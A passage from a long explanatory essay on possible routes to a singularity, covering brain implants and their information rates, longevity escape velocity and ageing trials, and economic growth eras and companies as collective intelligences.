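Neuralink's early results were uneven, but they suggest that a decoder can do a lot with a fraction of the electrodes. Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled out of place, and only 10 to 15 per cent of his electrodes were working when Musk discussed the case in August 2024. For the next recipient, Alex, the figure was 39 per cent, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* reports that Alex still controlled a cursor within five minutes of connecting the device, and within hours had beaten his best results with any other assistive technology.

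More than thirty people had received Neuralink's implant by November 2026, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, the kind a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. The implant remains experimental. People with ALS may be eligible for the trial. Neuralink did not say how many people will take part or how long the trial will last, according to Silverman in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

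Its rival Synchron avoids opening the skull. Surgeons pass a mesh tube carrying electrodes through a vein in the neck into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. Ten people received the implant in the company's early trials in Australia and the United States. The electrodes are further from the neurons and record less detail, so users make simple selections rather than steer a cursor freely.

In *Think Fast*, Paradromics advertises a data rate of more than 200 bits a second for its implant, over twenty times Neuralink's first reported performance. But the two figures measure different things. Neuralink's came from a person choosing targets. Paradromics played tones to sheep and decoded from their brains which tones they had heard. This is good evidence that the hardware can capture a lot of information, but the sheep weren't trying to communicate. In October 2026, Paradromics also reported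 more than four years of stable recordings in two sheep, which matters because an implant that fails early means more brain surgery.

All three companies are developing medical products first, but some also aim to enhance human abilities. Paradromics says it wants to "restore and enhance human capabilities". Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once the technology has proved safe, according to Contrary Research, which studies companies for investors. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, focuses most on enhancement. It launched in January 2026 with about $250 million and proposed to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue. Its launch announcement described a long research programme but included no results in people.

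Evidence that an implant can enhance a healthy brain is scarce. *The Butterfly Effect of Technology* (Shababi, 2025) lists brain-computer interfaces among the developments that could bring a singularity sooner. Its main evidence for enhancement is a 2011 experiment in which an implant improved memory in rats.

### The bandwidth argument

Musk wants healthy people to have implants so that humans can keep up with AI. In his view, people already have powerful computers but exchange information with them too slowly. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said in 2018. A high-bandwidth interface, which carries a lot of information each second, would let people live in what he calls symbiosis with AI.

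The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the brain produces finished thoughts faster than people can express them. The second is that communication takes up most of the time in intellectual work, so speeding it up would make a large difference.

Much depends on the second assumption. If someone spends a fraction *f* of their working time exchanging information with a computer, an infinitely fast link makes them at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as productive. A programmer who spends a quarter of the day typing and reading would become at most a third more productive, and one who spends half the day on it would at most double their output. To become ten times as productive, they would need to spend 90 per cent of their time on input and output, or the link would have to speed up their thinking as well.

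### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, challenge the first assumption. They estimate that human behaviour carries only about ten bits of information a second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so ten bits distinguish 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, possibilities. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that a typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

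The method counts only the outcomes that matter to a task. Hitting a key harder doesn't change the text, so it adds no information. Letters that a reader could have guessed add less information than unexpected ones, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is ten characters, or about ten bits, a second.

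Finger movement might explain that result, so Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, covers their eyes and solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder inspected it for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 65/5.5 = 11.8 bits a second with hardly any movement. Solving the cube took about as long as studying it, whereas it should have taken much longer if the hands were the bottleneck.

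The other figures run from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. There are two estimates for speech, 13 bits a second from a calculation like the typist's and 39 from a study of seventeen languages. They differ largely because the two methods make different allowances for how predictable speech is. Ten bits a second is therefore a rough estimate, accurate to within a factor of about five. But the eyes and other senses take in about a billion bits a second, a hundred million times more, so an error of that size hardly affects the comparison.

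Zheng and Meister call the belief in a much faster inner life "the Musk illusion". People could do any of a thousand things in the next second, so they feel able to do them all at once, but in practice they do one. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about ten bits a second, and that he could just as well use a telephone.

### An implant against a keyboard

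The table uses the same method to compare implants with ordinary typing and speech, counting five characters per word and one bit per character. The finger-typing implant, for example, produces 110 characters a minute, or about 1.8 bits a second.

| | Speed | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting implant (2021) | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Finger-typing implant (2026) | 110 characters a minute | 1.8 |
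| Speech implant (2023) | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Expert typist | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Presenter speaking English | 160 words a minute | 13 |

Neuralink's figures look much better than these. *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (Tesla North, 2026) reports that able-bodied people use a mouse at 8 to 10 bits a second and that several of the company's participants have exceeded that. *Рекорд мозга* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits a second in October 2026, a rate that seems to put an implant ahead of an expert typist.

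It does not, because the bits are different. Neuralink's test, called Webgrid, asks the user to click whichever square of a grid lights up. The squares light up at random, so no click is predictable and every one counts in full. Choosing among 30 equally likely keys in this way would be worth log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. At 11.32 bits a second, a user would make 2.3 choices a second, which is 138 letters or about 28 words a minute. As English text, that comes to 2.3 bits a second. If the typist's ten keystrokes a second also counted as random choices, the typist would score 49. (This flatters the typist somewhat, since people type random letters much more slowly.)

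The best cursor implant probably matches or beats a mouse but is still several times slower than a good typist. That is a remarkable result for someone who cannot move their hands, but a healthy person who switched to it from a keyboard would type more slowly.

### What the estimate leaves out

Neuroscientists who find the estimate convincing disagree about how widely it applies. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but suggested that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, makes such a calculation in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Describing the posture of fourteen groups of joints, with ten positions each, ten times a second takes about 465 bits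 a second. Balance and movement may need all of that information, even if the person only decided to walk to the door.

That is a sound objection to treating ten bits as the capacity of the whole nervous system. It supports Musk's case less, because his complaint is about getting thoughts out, and thoughts are the conscious part of what the nervous system does. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it".

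Angle also argues that a fast implant can be useful even if the mind is slow. A police camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, although the plate carries only a few characters. Similarly, a decoder may need detailed recordings from many neurons to recover one slow decision. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralysed person could direct a robot with a few spoken words, but Angle replies that many would rather feel that they were moving an arm themselves. Both points are good reasons to build better medical implants, but they do not suggest that a healthy person would think faster with one.

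A more serious gap is that every measurement in the survey comes from people using the bodies they have. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, Jiang (2026) accepts that a faster internal stream of plans or meanings could exist and that its size is an open question, but gives a reason to expect only modest gains. An implant may pick up a word that the user is reading silently, considering or deliberately holding back. The word counts as communication only once the user has selected and confirmed it, which can happen only as fast as attention allows. A better decoder can save the user some work by guessing what they mean, so the early gains may be large, but after that the speed depends on how fast the user can choose.

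The bit rate is also a poor measure of how good the thoughts are. Late in his life, the physicist Stephen Hawking could produce only about a word a minute, and people did not take this as a measure of his intelligence. A person who dictated a proof of a famous conjecture every afternoon would be superhuman even at ten bits a second. This further weakens the bandwidth argument, because superhuman intelligence does not require a fast link, even if one would help.

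### Bostrom's objection and a reply

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion ten years earlier, in *Superintelligence* (2014), by looking mainly at the information going into the brain. He thought implants were an unlikely route to superintelligence. Brain surgery can cause infection and bleeding. A paralysed patient may accept those risks, but a healthy person has little reason to, since a computer outside the body offers most of the same benefits. The eyes already deliver about ten million bits a second to the brain, which has a large visual system to interpret them. The slow step is making sense of the data, which a faster connection would not speed up.

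People also could not simply download knowledge or send each other whole thoughts. Computers can exchange files because they share standard formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing concepts, so a pattern of activity that means "chess" in one person may mean nothing in another. Jiang similarly argues that a pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's hands, muscles and years of correcting mistakes, none of which would be transferred by copying the activity into someone else's cortex.

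Bostrom argued that a brain able to learn to use an implant could learn from the same information shown on a screen or played as sound, without surgery. He was responding to the hope that a brain could learn to use an implant over time, as an infant's brain learns to use its eyes.

The best reply is that an implant might connect to the regions of the brain that hold memories or form plans, whereas eyes and ears lead only to the parts that handle sight and sound. The two halves of the brain already exchange signals through a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres, and a person's typing speed does not indicate how much that bundle can carry. If an artificial region joined the brain in the same way, most of its traffic would never have to pass through speech, fingers or conscious choice. The ten-bit limit would still apply to what the enlarged mind did, but not to the communication between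 its parts. Kurzweil hopes for roughly this from nanoscale devices in the brain.

The reply shows that Bostrom's objection is not a proof, and he didn't present it as one. But the objection does mean that advocates have to build an artificial region that can learn one particular brain's private code and do useful thinking in it. Providing enough bandwidth is the easier part. The two halves of a brain also have all of childhood to adapt to each other. *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that Neuralink has collected more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants. The company hopes to make decoders that work day after day without constant recalibration. Reliably decoding intended movements is still far from decoding a train of reasoning, let alone extending one.

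### Present implants and the four tests

Today's implants fail the level test because they let users express more of their thoughts without changing how well they think. Some users are better than most people at clicking on squares, but at no other task.

Brain implants may show a little feedback, since more users produce more recordings, which help engineers train better decoders, which attract more users. Progress so far has been slow. The best rate in a 2017 study at Stanford University was 3.7 bits a second, so Neuralink's 11.32 is a threefold rise in more than nine years, or one doubling about every six years. Musk predicted in August 2024 that his company would beat the record "by orders of magnitude in the years to come". Two years is too short to call that forecast wrong, but nothing in the figures suggests that the doubling time is getting shorter.

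Brain implants have developed slowly. In the BrainGate research programme, the first person to control a cursor with electrodes in the motor cortex received them in 2004, and the first pivotal trial in the United States won approval 22 years later. Regulators have had plenty of time to respond. The implants have not caused a rupture either, except perhaps in the lives of the recipients.

### A link of very high bandwidth

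Suppose engineers had a safe implant that carried a billion bits a second in each direction. Whether its users passed the level test would depend on what it connected to and how much of that the brain could use. If the implant only delivered an AI's answers faster, any superhuman ability would still belong to the AI. But if it worked like the artificial region in the reply to Bostrom, even one person who understood and directed the result would meet Vinge's condition that the users themselves be superhumanly intelligent.

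They might then design a better implant, which is the feedback that Yudkowsky and Chalmers describe. If the biological half stayed the same, each upgrade to the link would save less time than the one before, and the gains would level off as in the productivity calculation above. The gains could keep growing only if more and more of the thinking moved into the artificial half.

The need for surgery would slow the spread of brain implants. Surgeons perform roughly 300 million operations a year worldwide, and if a tenth of these were brain implants, reaching eight billion people would take more than 250 years. But the software in an enhanced person's artificial half could change overnight, so a small enhanced group might advance too fast for everyone else to keep up, long before most people could choose to join it.

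Such a link could also fundamentally change human life without making any individual a genius. If people could share memories and intentions directly, many assumptions behind law and ordinary life would no longer hold, including that thoughts are private and that each decision belongs to one person. That might fit Ulam's description of a singularity. But this kind of sharing would require a common code between brains, which more bandwidth alone would not provide.

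## Life-extending medicine

Kurzweil and other advocates of a gradual singularity often discuss life extension alongside implants and wearable computers, although a treatment for ageing need not connect anyone to a computer or make them more intelligent. Like an intelligence explosion, life extension has a threshold. If medicine added a year of remaining life for every year that passed, people would stop getting closer to death from old age. Medicine is far from that point. Reaching it would transform human life, but it would not be a singularity under most definitions.

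### De Grey's comparison

Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who works on reversing ageing, compared the two ideas in a 2009 essay, summarised in Fight Aging!'s *The Methuselarity*. He called the threshold the "Methuselarity", after the biblical Methuselah, who lived for 969 years. In a talk that year, he credited the word to a friend, Paul Hynek, who had noticed the similarity to the technological singularity.

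De Grey thinks of the body as a machine. Its normal chemistry causes damage, and enough accumulated damage causes disease. In his view, treating the diseases comes too late because the damage behind them keeps growing, and preventing the damage would mean altering a chemistry that biologists barely understand. He instead wants doctors to repair the damage at intervals, as owners of vintage cars do. For example, doctors would use stem cells to replace dead cells.

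The first repairs might give a middle-aged person only 30 extra years, because doctors could not yet repair some kinds of damage. But the person would not need treatment again for 15 or 20 years, and by then doctors could repair some of the damage left from the first treatment. De Grey uses "longevity escape velocity" to mean the slowest rate of improvement in treatment that keeps the person ahead of the remaining damage.

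The required rate of progress falls as the person gets older. Suppose the hard-to-repair damage builds up evenly through life. Between the ages of 40 and 60 the total grows by half, so doctors must learn to repair a third of the damage they previously couldn't repair to keep the person from being worse off at 60 than at 40. Between 60 and 80 they need to repair only a quarter, and between 180 and 200 only a tenth. De Grey's example also starts with a third and then a quarter. The Methuselarity can therefore happen even if progress slows down, unlike an intelligence explosion, which requires progress to speed up.

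De Grey also contrasts the singularity, in which machines become ever more capable, with medicine, which tries to keep people as they are. But he thinks the Methuselarity would affect people more abruptly than the singularity. Computers will have changed beyond recognition before they reach human-level intelligence, whereas longevity would go from a very gradual increase to an indefinite span "just like that". He also thinks the two could work together. By his figures, a third of deaths worldwide, and a tenth in industrialised countries, have causes other than ageing, and very capable machines might prevent many of these.

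His confidence comes partly from the history of technology, in which refinements tend to follow a breakthrough fairly smoothly. But he accepts that breakthroughs, such as powered flight, are very hard to predict. His argument begins with a breakthrough that nobody has made yet, the set of therapies that would add the first 30 extra years of life.

The two ideas became linked partly because the same people discussed both. De Grey advised the Singularity Institute and spoke about longevity at its first Singularity Summit, as *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (2007) records. The link was also personal, since de Grey wrote in *The Unmasking of True Human Nature* (2009) that if he lived to see the defeat of ageing, he could expect to see many other momentous technologies too. This gives people who look forward to the singularity a reason to care about their health. It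 does not make longer life part of the singularity, just as helping many people live to see the Moon landings did not make the polio vaccine part of the space programme.

### The arithmetic of escape velocity

Most writers define longevity escape velocity in terms of life expectancy, without relying on de Grey's theory of damage. In *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)* (2026), the science writer Andrew Steele gives the example of a child born in the 1950s for whom each medical advance arrives in time to prevent the next likely cause of death. A new vaccine protects the child from polio, statins prevent a heart attack in the 2000s, and the same person lives long enough to receive a cancer treatment developed in the 2020s.

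Suppose a person has 25 years of expected life left. Each year that passes uses up one of them, and medical progress adds *g* years back. After *t* years, the remaining life expectancy *R* is:

*R* = 25 − (1 − *g*) × *t*

It reaches zero after 25/(1 − *g*) years.

| Years added per year (*g*) | Years until the balance runs out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 125 |
| 0.9 | 250 |
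| 1 | never |

The same increase in *g* adds far more years of life near the threshold. Raising *g* from 0.2 to 0.3 gives the person about four and a half more years, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 gives them 125. At *g* = 1 the formula has a singular point, as some of the growth curves in the first section do. But here the length of a life becomes infinite while medical progress stays at a constant rate. Nothing in the model becomes more intelligent or improves its own ability to improve. Ordinary researchers would be enough if they added one year of life expectancy every year indefinitely.

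In practice *g* would change over time. If it rose steadily from 0.2 to 1, people would lose an average of 0.4 years of life expectancy per year until it reached 1. Someone with 25 years left could therefore wait about 62 years for that threshold, and someone with ten years left could wait 25.

The model also treats average life expectancy as the number of years one person has left. In the US life table quoted by Haidamashko (2026), of the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, a 60-year-old man can expect another 21.79 years, and a 61-year-old man 21.04. The figure falls by only three quarters of a year because about 1.2 per cent of the men die at 60 and are no longer counted in the average. If medicine could keep a group of men at that level of risk for ever, about 1.2 per cent of those still alive would die each year, and half the group would be dead within sixty years. "Never" in the table means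 that the average number of years left stops falling.

A single value of *g* also hides differences between ages. A treatment that saves newborns raises life expectancy at birth but doesn't help a 60-year-old live longer. The model doesn't distinguish healthy years from years of illness, or people who can afford a treatment from people who can't. Fight Aging! adds that life expectancy is calculated from past deaths, so it may take a decade or more to reflect a medical advance.

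### Kurzweil's date

Kurzweil has given several dates for longevity escape velocity, ranging from 2029 to around 2032. On the podcast StarTalk, he said that people "in touch with the technology" would reach it by 2029. In his 2024 book, in an extract published by Fortune, he predicted it "by around 2030" for "the most diligent and informed people". In early 2025 he told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, "By around 2032, you'll be able to actually get back a full year," according to the news digest Arpu. Switzer's *Legendary futurist predicts the ‘end of ageing’* (2026) reports that he kept to 2032 in interviews this year, although Haidamashko's article from late November quotes an undated remark in which he gave 2029.

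*'By 2032, we will defeat aging'* (Gefen, 2026) reports that Kurzweil claims death from ageing would stop being inevitable, though he accepts that people would still die from accidents, violence and infections. According to the book extract, by the end of the 2030s medical nanorobots in the bloodstream will adjust hormones, oxygen and nutrients and take over some of the work of failing organs. This part of the forecast depends on the same undeveloped technology as his predicted link between the brain and the cloud.

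The forecast applies only to "diligent and informed" people, which makes it harder to check. Such people already live longer than average because they tend to smoke less, earn more and see doctors sooner. If a group of them did unusually well in the 2030s, it would be hard to tell how much new medicine had contributed.

His record is also weaker on biology than on computing. In 2009 he expected that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, says this does not seem to have happened. Even researchers who share his hopes give later dates. According to Switzer, de Grey sees roughly a 50 per cent chance of reaching the threshold by the mid-to-late 2030s, while the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050.

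### What life expectancy has done

Kurzweil says that research already gives people back about four months for every year they live, or *g* = 0.33. The measured gains are smaller. The epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues, in a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, studied deaths from 1990 to 2019 in eight of the countries where people live longest, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Haidamashko reports that life expectancy at birth rose by an average of 6.5 years in the eight countries and Hong Kong. Over 29 years that is a *g* of 0.22, or about two and a half months a year. The gains mostly slowed over time, and each further year of life expectancy required a larger cut in death rates than the one before.

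Preventing deaths early in life raises average life expectancy far more than preventing them in old age. Preventing one death per thousand newborns, each of whom might otherwise live for 80 years, adds about 29 days. Preventing one death per thousand 85-year-olds, who may have six years left, adds about two days for that group. Much of the twentieth century's progress came from saving children and young adults, and rich countries have few deaths at those ages left to prevent.

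Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, reached a similar conclusion by following people born in the same year through life. They used several methods to forecast life expectancy for people in high-income countries born between 1939 and 2000, most of whom are still alive. All the methods predicted substantially slower gains than earlier generations had. More than half of the slowdown came from death rates under age five, which had less room to fall. Those deaths are already recorded, so a reversal is unlikely even if the forecasts for old age are too pessimistic.

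These results are strong evidence against extrapolating the old trend to escape velocity, but weaker evidence about what a treatment for ageing could do, because no such treatment contributed to the trend. Olshansky's paper concludes that radical life extension is implausible this century in the longest-lived countries unless researchers find a way to slow biological ageing substantially. Olshansky favours that research because it could give people more healthy years, but he dismisses longevity escape velocity as "voodoo demography".

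Existing medicine may be able to prevent some of the slowdown. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* found slower improvement after 2011 in every country it covered except Norway. Progress against heart disease and cancer had weakened in many of these countries, and obesity had risen steadily. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026) reports that life expectancy is still rising in leading regions of Spain, Italy and Switzerland. Many experts in the 1960s thought death rates had little further to fall, shortly before better prevention and treatment of heart disease brought them down again. Another such success would help, but it might only restore *g* to 0.2 or 0.3.

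### Trials of treatments for ageing

The closest thing to a human test of rejuvenation is a small trial in people with damaged optic nerves. The treatment, ER-100 from the Boston company Life Biosciences, uses partial cell reprogramming. Shinya Yamanaka, who shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in medicine for this work, showed that four genes can return an adult cell to an embryo-like state. A cell that goes all the way back loses its function and can form a tumour. ER-100 uses three of the genes to take cells only part of the way, and leaves out c-Myc, the one most closely linked to cancer.

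Doctors inject the treatment into the eye, and the patient then takes an antibiotic daily for eight weeks to switch the genes on, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the trial in January 2026. Life Biosciences (2026) announced the first treatment on 9 June and gave safety as the trial's main aim, with vision as an additional measure. The trial's registry entry, reproduced in Tundra Space's *A Phase 1 Single Dose Study to Evaluate the Safety and Tolerability*, lists 18 participants aged 40 to 85. Each receives one dose, and doctors follow them for up to five years.

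The first results, from three people with glaucoma, came on 8 October. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reports that the treatment appeared safe and that two of the three showed early signs of better vision. An independent safety committee then allowed the company to triple the dose for the next group. The results are encouraging for a first trial, but three patients are too few to show that the treatment works, especially because visual-field test scores vary and people often improve with practice.

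Even a clear success in the eye would be limited to one tissue. The eye is small and easy to examine, and a doctor can treat it without exposing much of the body to the treatment. Extending life would also require rejuvenating the heart, blood vessels, brain and immune system, each by the right amount. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by a cancer cell biologist, expresses doubt that researchers can strike this balance across all the body's cells without serious side effects.

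Other recent trials fit de Grey's idea of repair without trying to reverse ageing. Steele describes one in which 10 of 12 people with type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin injections after receiving insulin-producing cells grown from stem cells. Lab-grown brain cells for Parkinson's disease have reached late-stage trials. These treatments could add years to the lives of people who need them, but they would raise average life expectancy only slightly, because someone cured of one disease in old age is still at risk from others.

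For that reason Olshansky wants trials of ageing treatments to count deaths from every cause and to compare treated people with similar untreated people. If a treatment is supposed to add 20 years of life, researchers can't confirm it until people have lived those years. The ER-100 trial will not finish until March 2032, the year in which Kurzweil expects people to start getting back a full year of life expectancy for each year they live. If he is right, nobody could prove it for decades.

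### Whether AI could make up the difference

Kurzweil and several leaders of AI companies expect AI to speed up this work. Steele quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Steele also quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who thinks the end of disease may be possible "within the next decade or so". Kurzweil told Science Friday that researchers had worked out the shapes of about 170,000 proteins before DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of 200 million.

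Amodei's range amounts to a speed-up of between five and twenty times. Even a fivefold speed-up would raise *g* from 0.2 to 1, which is escape velocity, if life expectancy rose in proportion to research. But it has not done so. Part of the 0.2 came from changes such as less smoking, which faster research would not accelerate, and the declining gains suggest that each further year of life expectancy will take more research than the last.

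Designing a drug sooner with AI also does not shorten a five-year follow-up. Kurzweil argues that biological simulators will replace many trials and produce the same evidence in hours. That is plausible for some questions, such as whether a molecule binds to its target. Ageing is harder to simulate, because developers would have to check the simulator's predictions against people who had lived with the treatment for a long time, and no such people exist yet. The best hope for faster evidence may be a measurement taken after a year or two that reliably predicts lifespan, but researchers would also need long trials to show that it does.

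### Applying the tests to longer lives

Life-extending medicine fails the level test, and reaching longevity escape velocity would not change that. A scientist with 200 years of experience might surpass anyone alive today, but the first such scientist could not exist until late in the next century, and it is unclear how much of that experience a human could remember.

Medical tools such as gene editing help researchers develop later treatments, but this feedback has not sped up gains in life expectancy, which have slowed. De Grey's argument does not require an explosion, because the rate of improvement it needs falls over time.

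The present gains of two or three months a year also fail the speed test, because governments have had decades to raise retirement ages and plan for older populations. Many have done it badly, and the economist Daron Acemoglu argues in *The Silver Linings Of an Aging World* (2026) that institutions still need to adapt to longer lives. Reaching the threshold could put some of them under sudden pressure. A pension fund that had promised people an income for life would face payments with no foreseeable end as soon as its actuaries accepted that the threshold had been reached. Most other effects would be slow, because a person of 60 would still take ninety years to reach 150.

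The strongest case for counting an end to ageing as a singularity comes from the rupture test. Today's medicine does not pass that test, because longer lives have changed families and pensions in ways that people could largely foresee. By contrast, if ageing were defeated and people lived for an average of 1,000 years, a stable population of eight billion could have only eight million births a year, compared with about 130 million now. Children under 18 would make up less than 2 per cent of the population, instead of nearly a third. If births continued at today's rate and people no longer died of ageing, leaving only the third of deaths that de Grey attributes to other causes, the population would grow by more than a billion every decade.

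Much of the world's property and power also changes hands when people die. If they did not age, a dictator, a family firm's founder or a judge appointed for life might keep their position for centuries. A promise to stay married until death could bind a couple for far longer than they imagined when they made it. Societies could respond with term limits, new inheritance laws or careers that start again every fifty years, but nobody knows from experience whether these would work.

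People disagreed about this prospect long before there was a trial. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) describes a radio debate between the bioethicist Leon Kass and the biologist David Sinclair, who later co-founded Life Biosciences. Sinclair thought fears of extreme life extension were unfounded because medicine could lengthen lives only modestly, perhaps by 30 per cent. Kass replied that modest successes in science often lead to much larger ones. De Grey agreed with Kass on this point, but he wanted to defeat aging, while Kass wanted people to "resist the siren song of the conquest of aging and death".

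*The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* argues that people cannot confidently judge whether an ageless life would be better or worse than their own, and concludes that devoting ourselves to engineering one is not rational. The conclusion seems too strong, since someone can reasonably want to avoid dementia without knowing what life is like at 300. But the premise resembles Vinge's claim that our models of the world would fail once there were superhuman minds, except that here they would fail without anyone becoming more intelligent.

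An end to ageing could therefore fit Ulam's description of a singularity, after which human affairs could not continue as before, but not the definitions of Good, Vinge and Chalmers. It would not clearly be a merger of humans with technology either. Kurzweil's nanorobots would make people part machine, but someone whose cells were repaired by an injection might carry no device.

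## Industrial growth, companies and digital networks

Some writers look for the singularity in society as a whole. In their view, people and machines merged long ago in factories, markets, companies and communication networks, and these systems already do things that no individual could do or fully understand. If they are right, the singularity may be well under way, or may have ended before anyone alive today was born.

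### The industrial revolution

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, wrote that the singularity was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. He finds everything people expect of a future singularity in the long nineteenth century. Technology grew exponentially, in ways that even geniuses failed to predict. Old limits of distance and time disappeared, and people embraced "the fusion of humanity and machines". Shalizi gives markets and bureaucracies the role that others give a superintelligent computer, because they process information on a vast scale and control even the people who make them up.

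His list does not include greater-than-human intelligence. He thinks markets and bureaucracies calculate constantly but "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". His claim is therefore about a break in human life, the kind of change Ulam's sentence describes.

The economic historian Brad DeLong, who takes up the idea, observes that even in the oldest professions, people's ancestors would barely recognise the pattern of a working day. But he divides the change into two stages, 1750 to 1870 and 1870 to 2010, and thinks the second set the patterns of modern life. On his account, 1918 is much too early an end date. Ulam and von Neumann probably would not have accepted that date either, since in the 1950s they spoke of a singularity that humanity seemed to be approaching.

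### Hanson's growth eras

The economist Robin Hanson makes this view measurable. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he describes a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends" and looks for one in the time the world economy takes to double. Nobody recorded the output of hunter-gatherers, so he uses their population instead. It grew from about 10,000 to 4 million in roughly two million years, which is nearly nine doublings, or one about every quarter of a million years.

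| Era | Time to double | Speed compared with the era before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 so far |

Growth was roughly exponential within each era (*p* = 1 in the growth equation of the first section), and the constant *c* jumped between eras. Each jump was quick by the standards of its time. The transition to farming took a few millennia, and the transition to industry took a few centuries.

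Hanson expects that another such jump would make the economy double every week to every month. His own ratios give a slower result, since 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 is three months. He suggests a date of around 2075 by comparison with a still earlier era, the growth of animal brains, which lasted for 16 doublings. But two jumps are very little evidence for the size or date of a third. Hanson wrote in an earlier paper, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), that the data only "weakly" suggest a new era within a century.

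Hanson's proposed cause is more convincing than his date. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so the economy's permanent shortage is of human time and attention. Machines that could do most mental work as well as people would end that shortage without being more intelligent than people, because a factory can make a machine much faster than a family can raise a worker. Hanson's singularity could therefore happen without passing the level test. He also doubts the most dramatic form of Good's explosion, writing on his blog Overcoming Bias that he finds it hard to accept a "local explosion" in a single machine built by a single project.

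### Companies as superintelligences

Ramez Naam, a novelist who has taught at Singularity University, uses companies to argue that a superhuman intelligence need not cause an intelligence explosion. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the writer George Dvorsky, he calls corporations "semi-autonomous super-human intelligences" that work to increase their own abilities. He points out that they have not had a fast takeoff and that they keep selling him useful things.

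Naam used the chip maker Intel as an example in a 2014 essay, according to a comment on SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014). Thousands of Intel engineers design new chips on computers that run on earlier chips. This resembles Good's loop, with a company in place of the machine. The result was Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, rather than a hard takeoff.

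The commenter replied that the combined intelligence of Intel's people and chips was growing exponentially, which seemed to contradict Naam. But exponential growth need not be explosive. A post on the technology-policy blog Princeton CITP gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest. Better chips alone have not even been enough to sustain the old pace, because keeping up with Moore's law is getting more expensive, according to an essay for Open Philanthropy.

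Naam also offered a mathematical argument, which Gwern quotes and criticises in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam wrote that if doubling the intelligence of a design makes it four times as hard to produce, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The figure does not fit his own example, in which the team built an AI twice as intelligent as itself.

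One of Naam's readers, Paul Baumbart, made a better model, in which a mind of intelligence 1 can build a mind of intelligence 2. If the difficulty that a mind can handle is proportional to its intelligence *I*, its successor has intelligence

*I*(next) = 2 × √*I*

The values for successive generations are then 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on. They keep rising but never pass 4, so Naam's conclusion holds despite his arithmetic mistake.

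Gwern objects that the argument holds computing power fixed. If a thousand times more hardware let each mind handle problems a thousand times harder, the ceiling in this model would rise from 4 to 4,000. Gwern also points out that many problems with no fast exact solution have fast approximate ones. These are strong objections to treating Naam's limit as a law of nature, but they don't settle how quickly an AI could get the extra hardware, which depends on factories and money as well as intelligence.

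The main reply to the Intel example is that companies consist of human minds and inherit their speed and limits. Intel's engineers did not think a thousand times faster when its chips became a thousand times faster, and every idea still had to occur to someone and then reach colleagues through speech and writing. A company that wants another first-rate engineer has to find someone who took more than twenty years to raise and educate. Hanson expects machine minds to escape this limit, because their owners could train a few intensively and copy the best. He thinks organisations run by such minds would outpace slow human committees.

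We can therefore learn much from the history of companies about what happens when tools improve and the people using them stay the same. Good's argument is about designers who themselves improve with each generation, a case no company had faced when Naam was writing.

### Group minds

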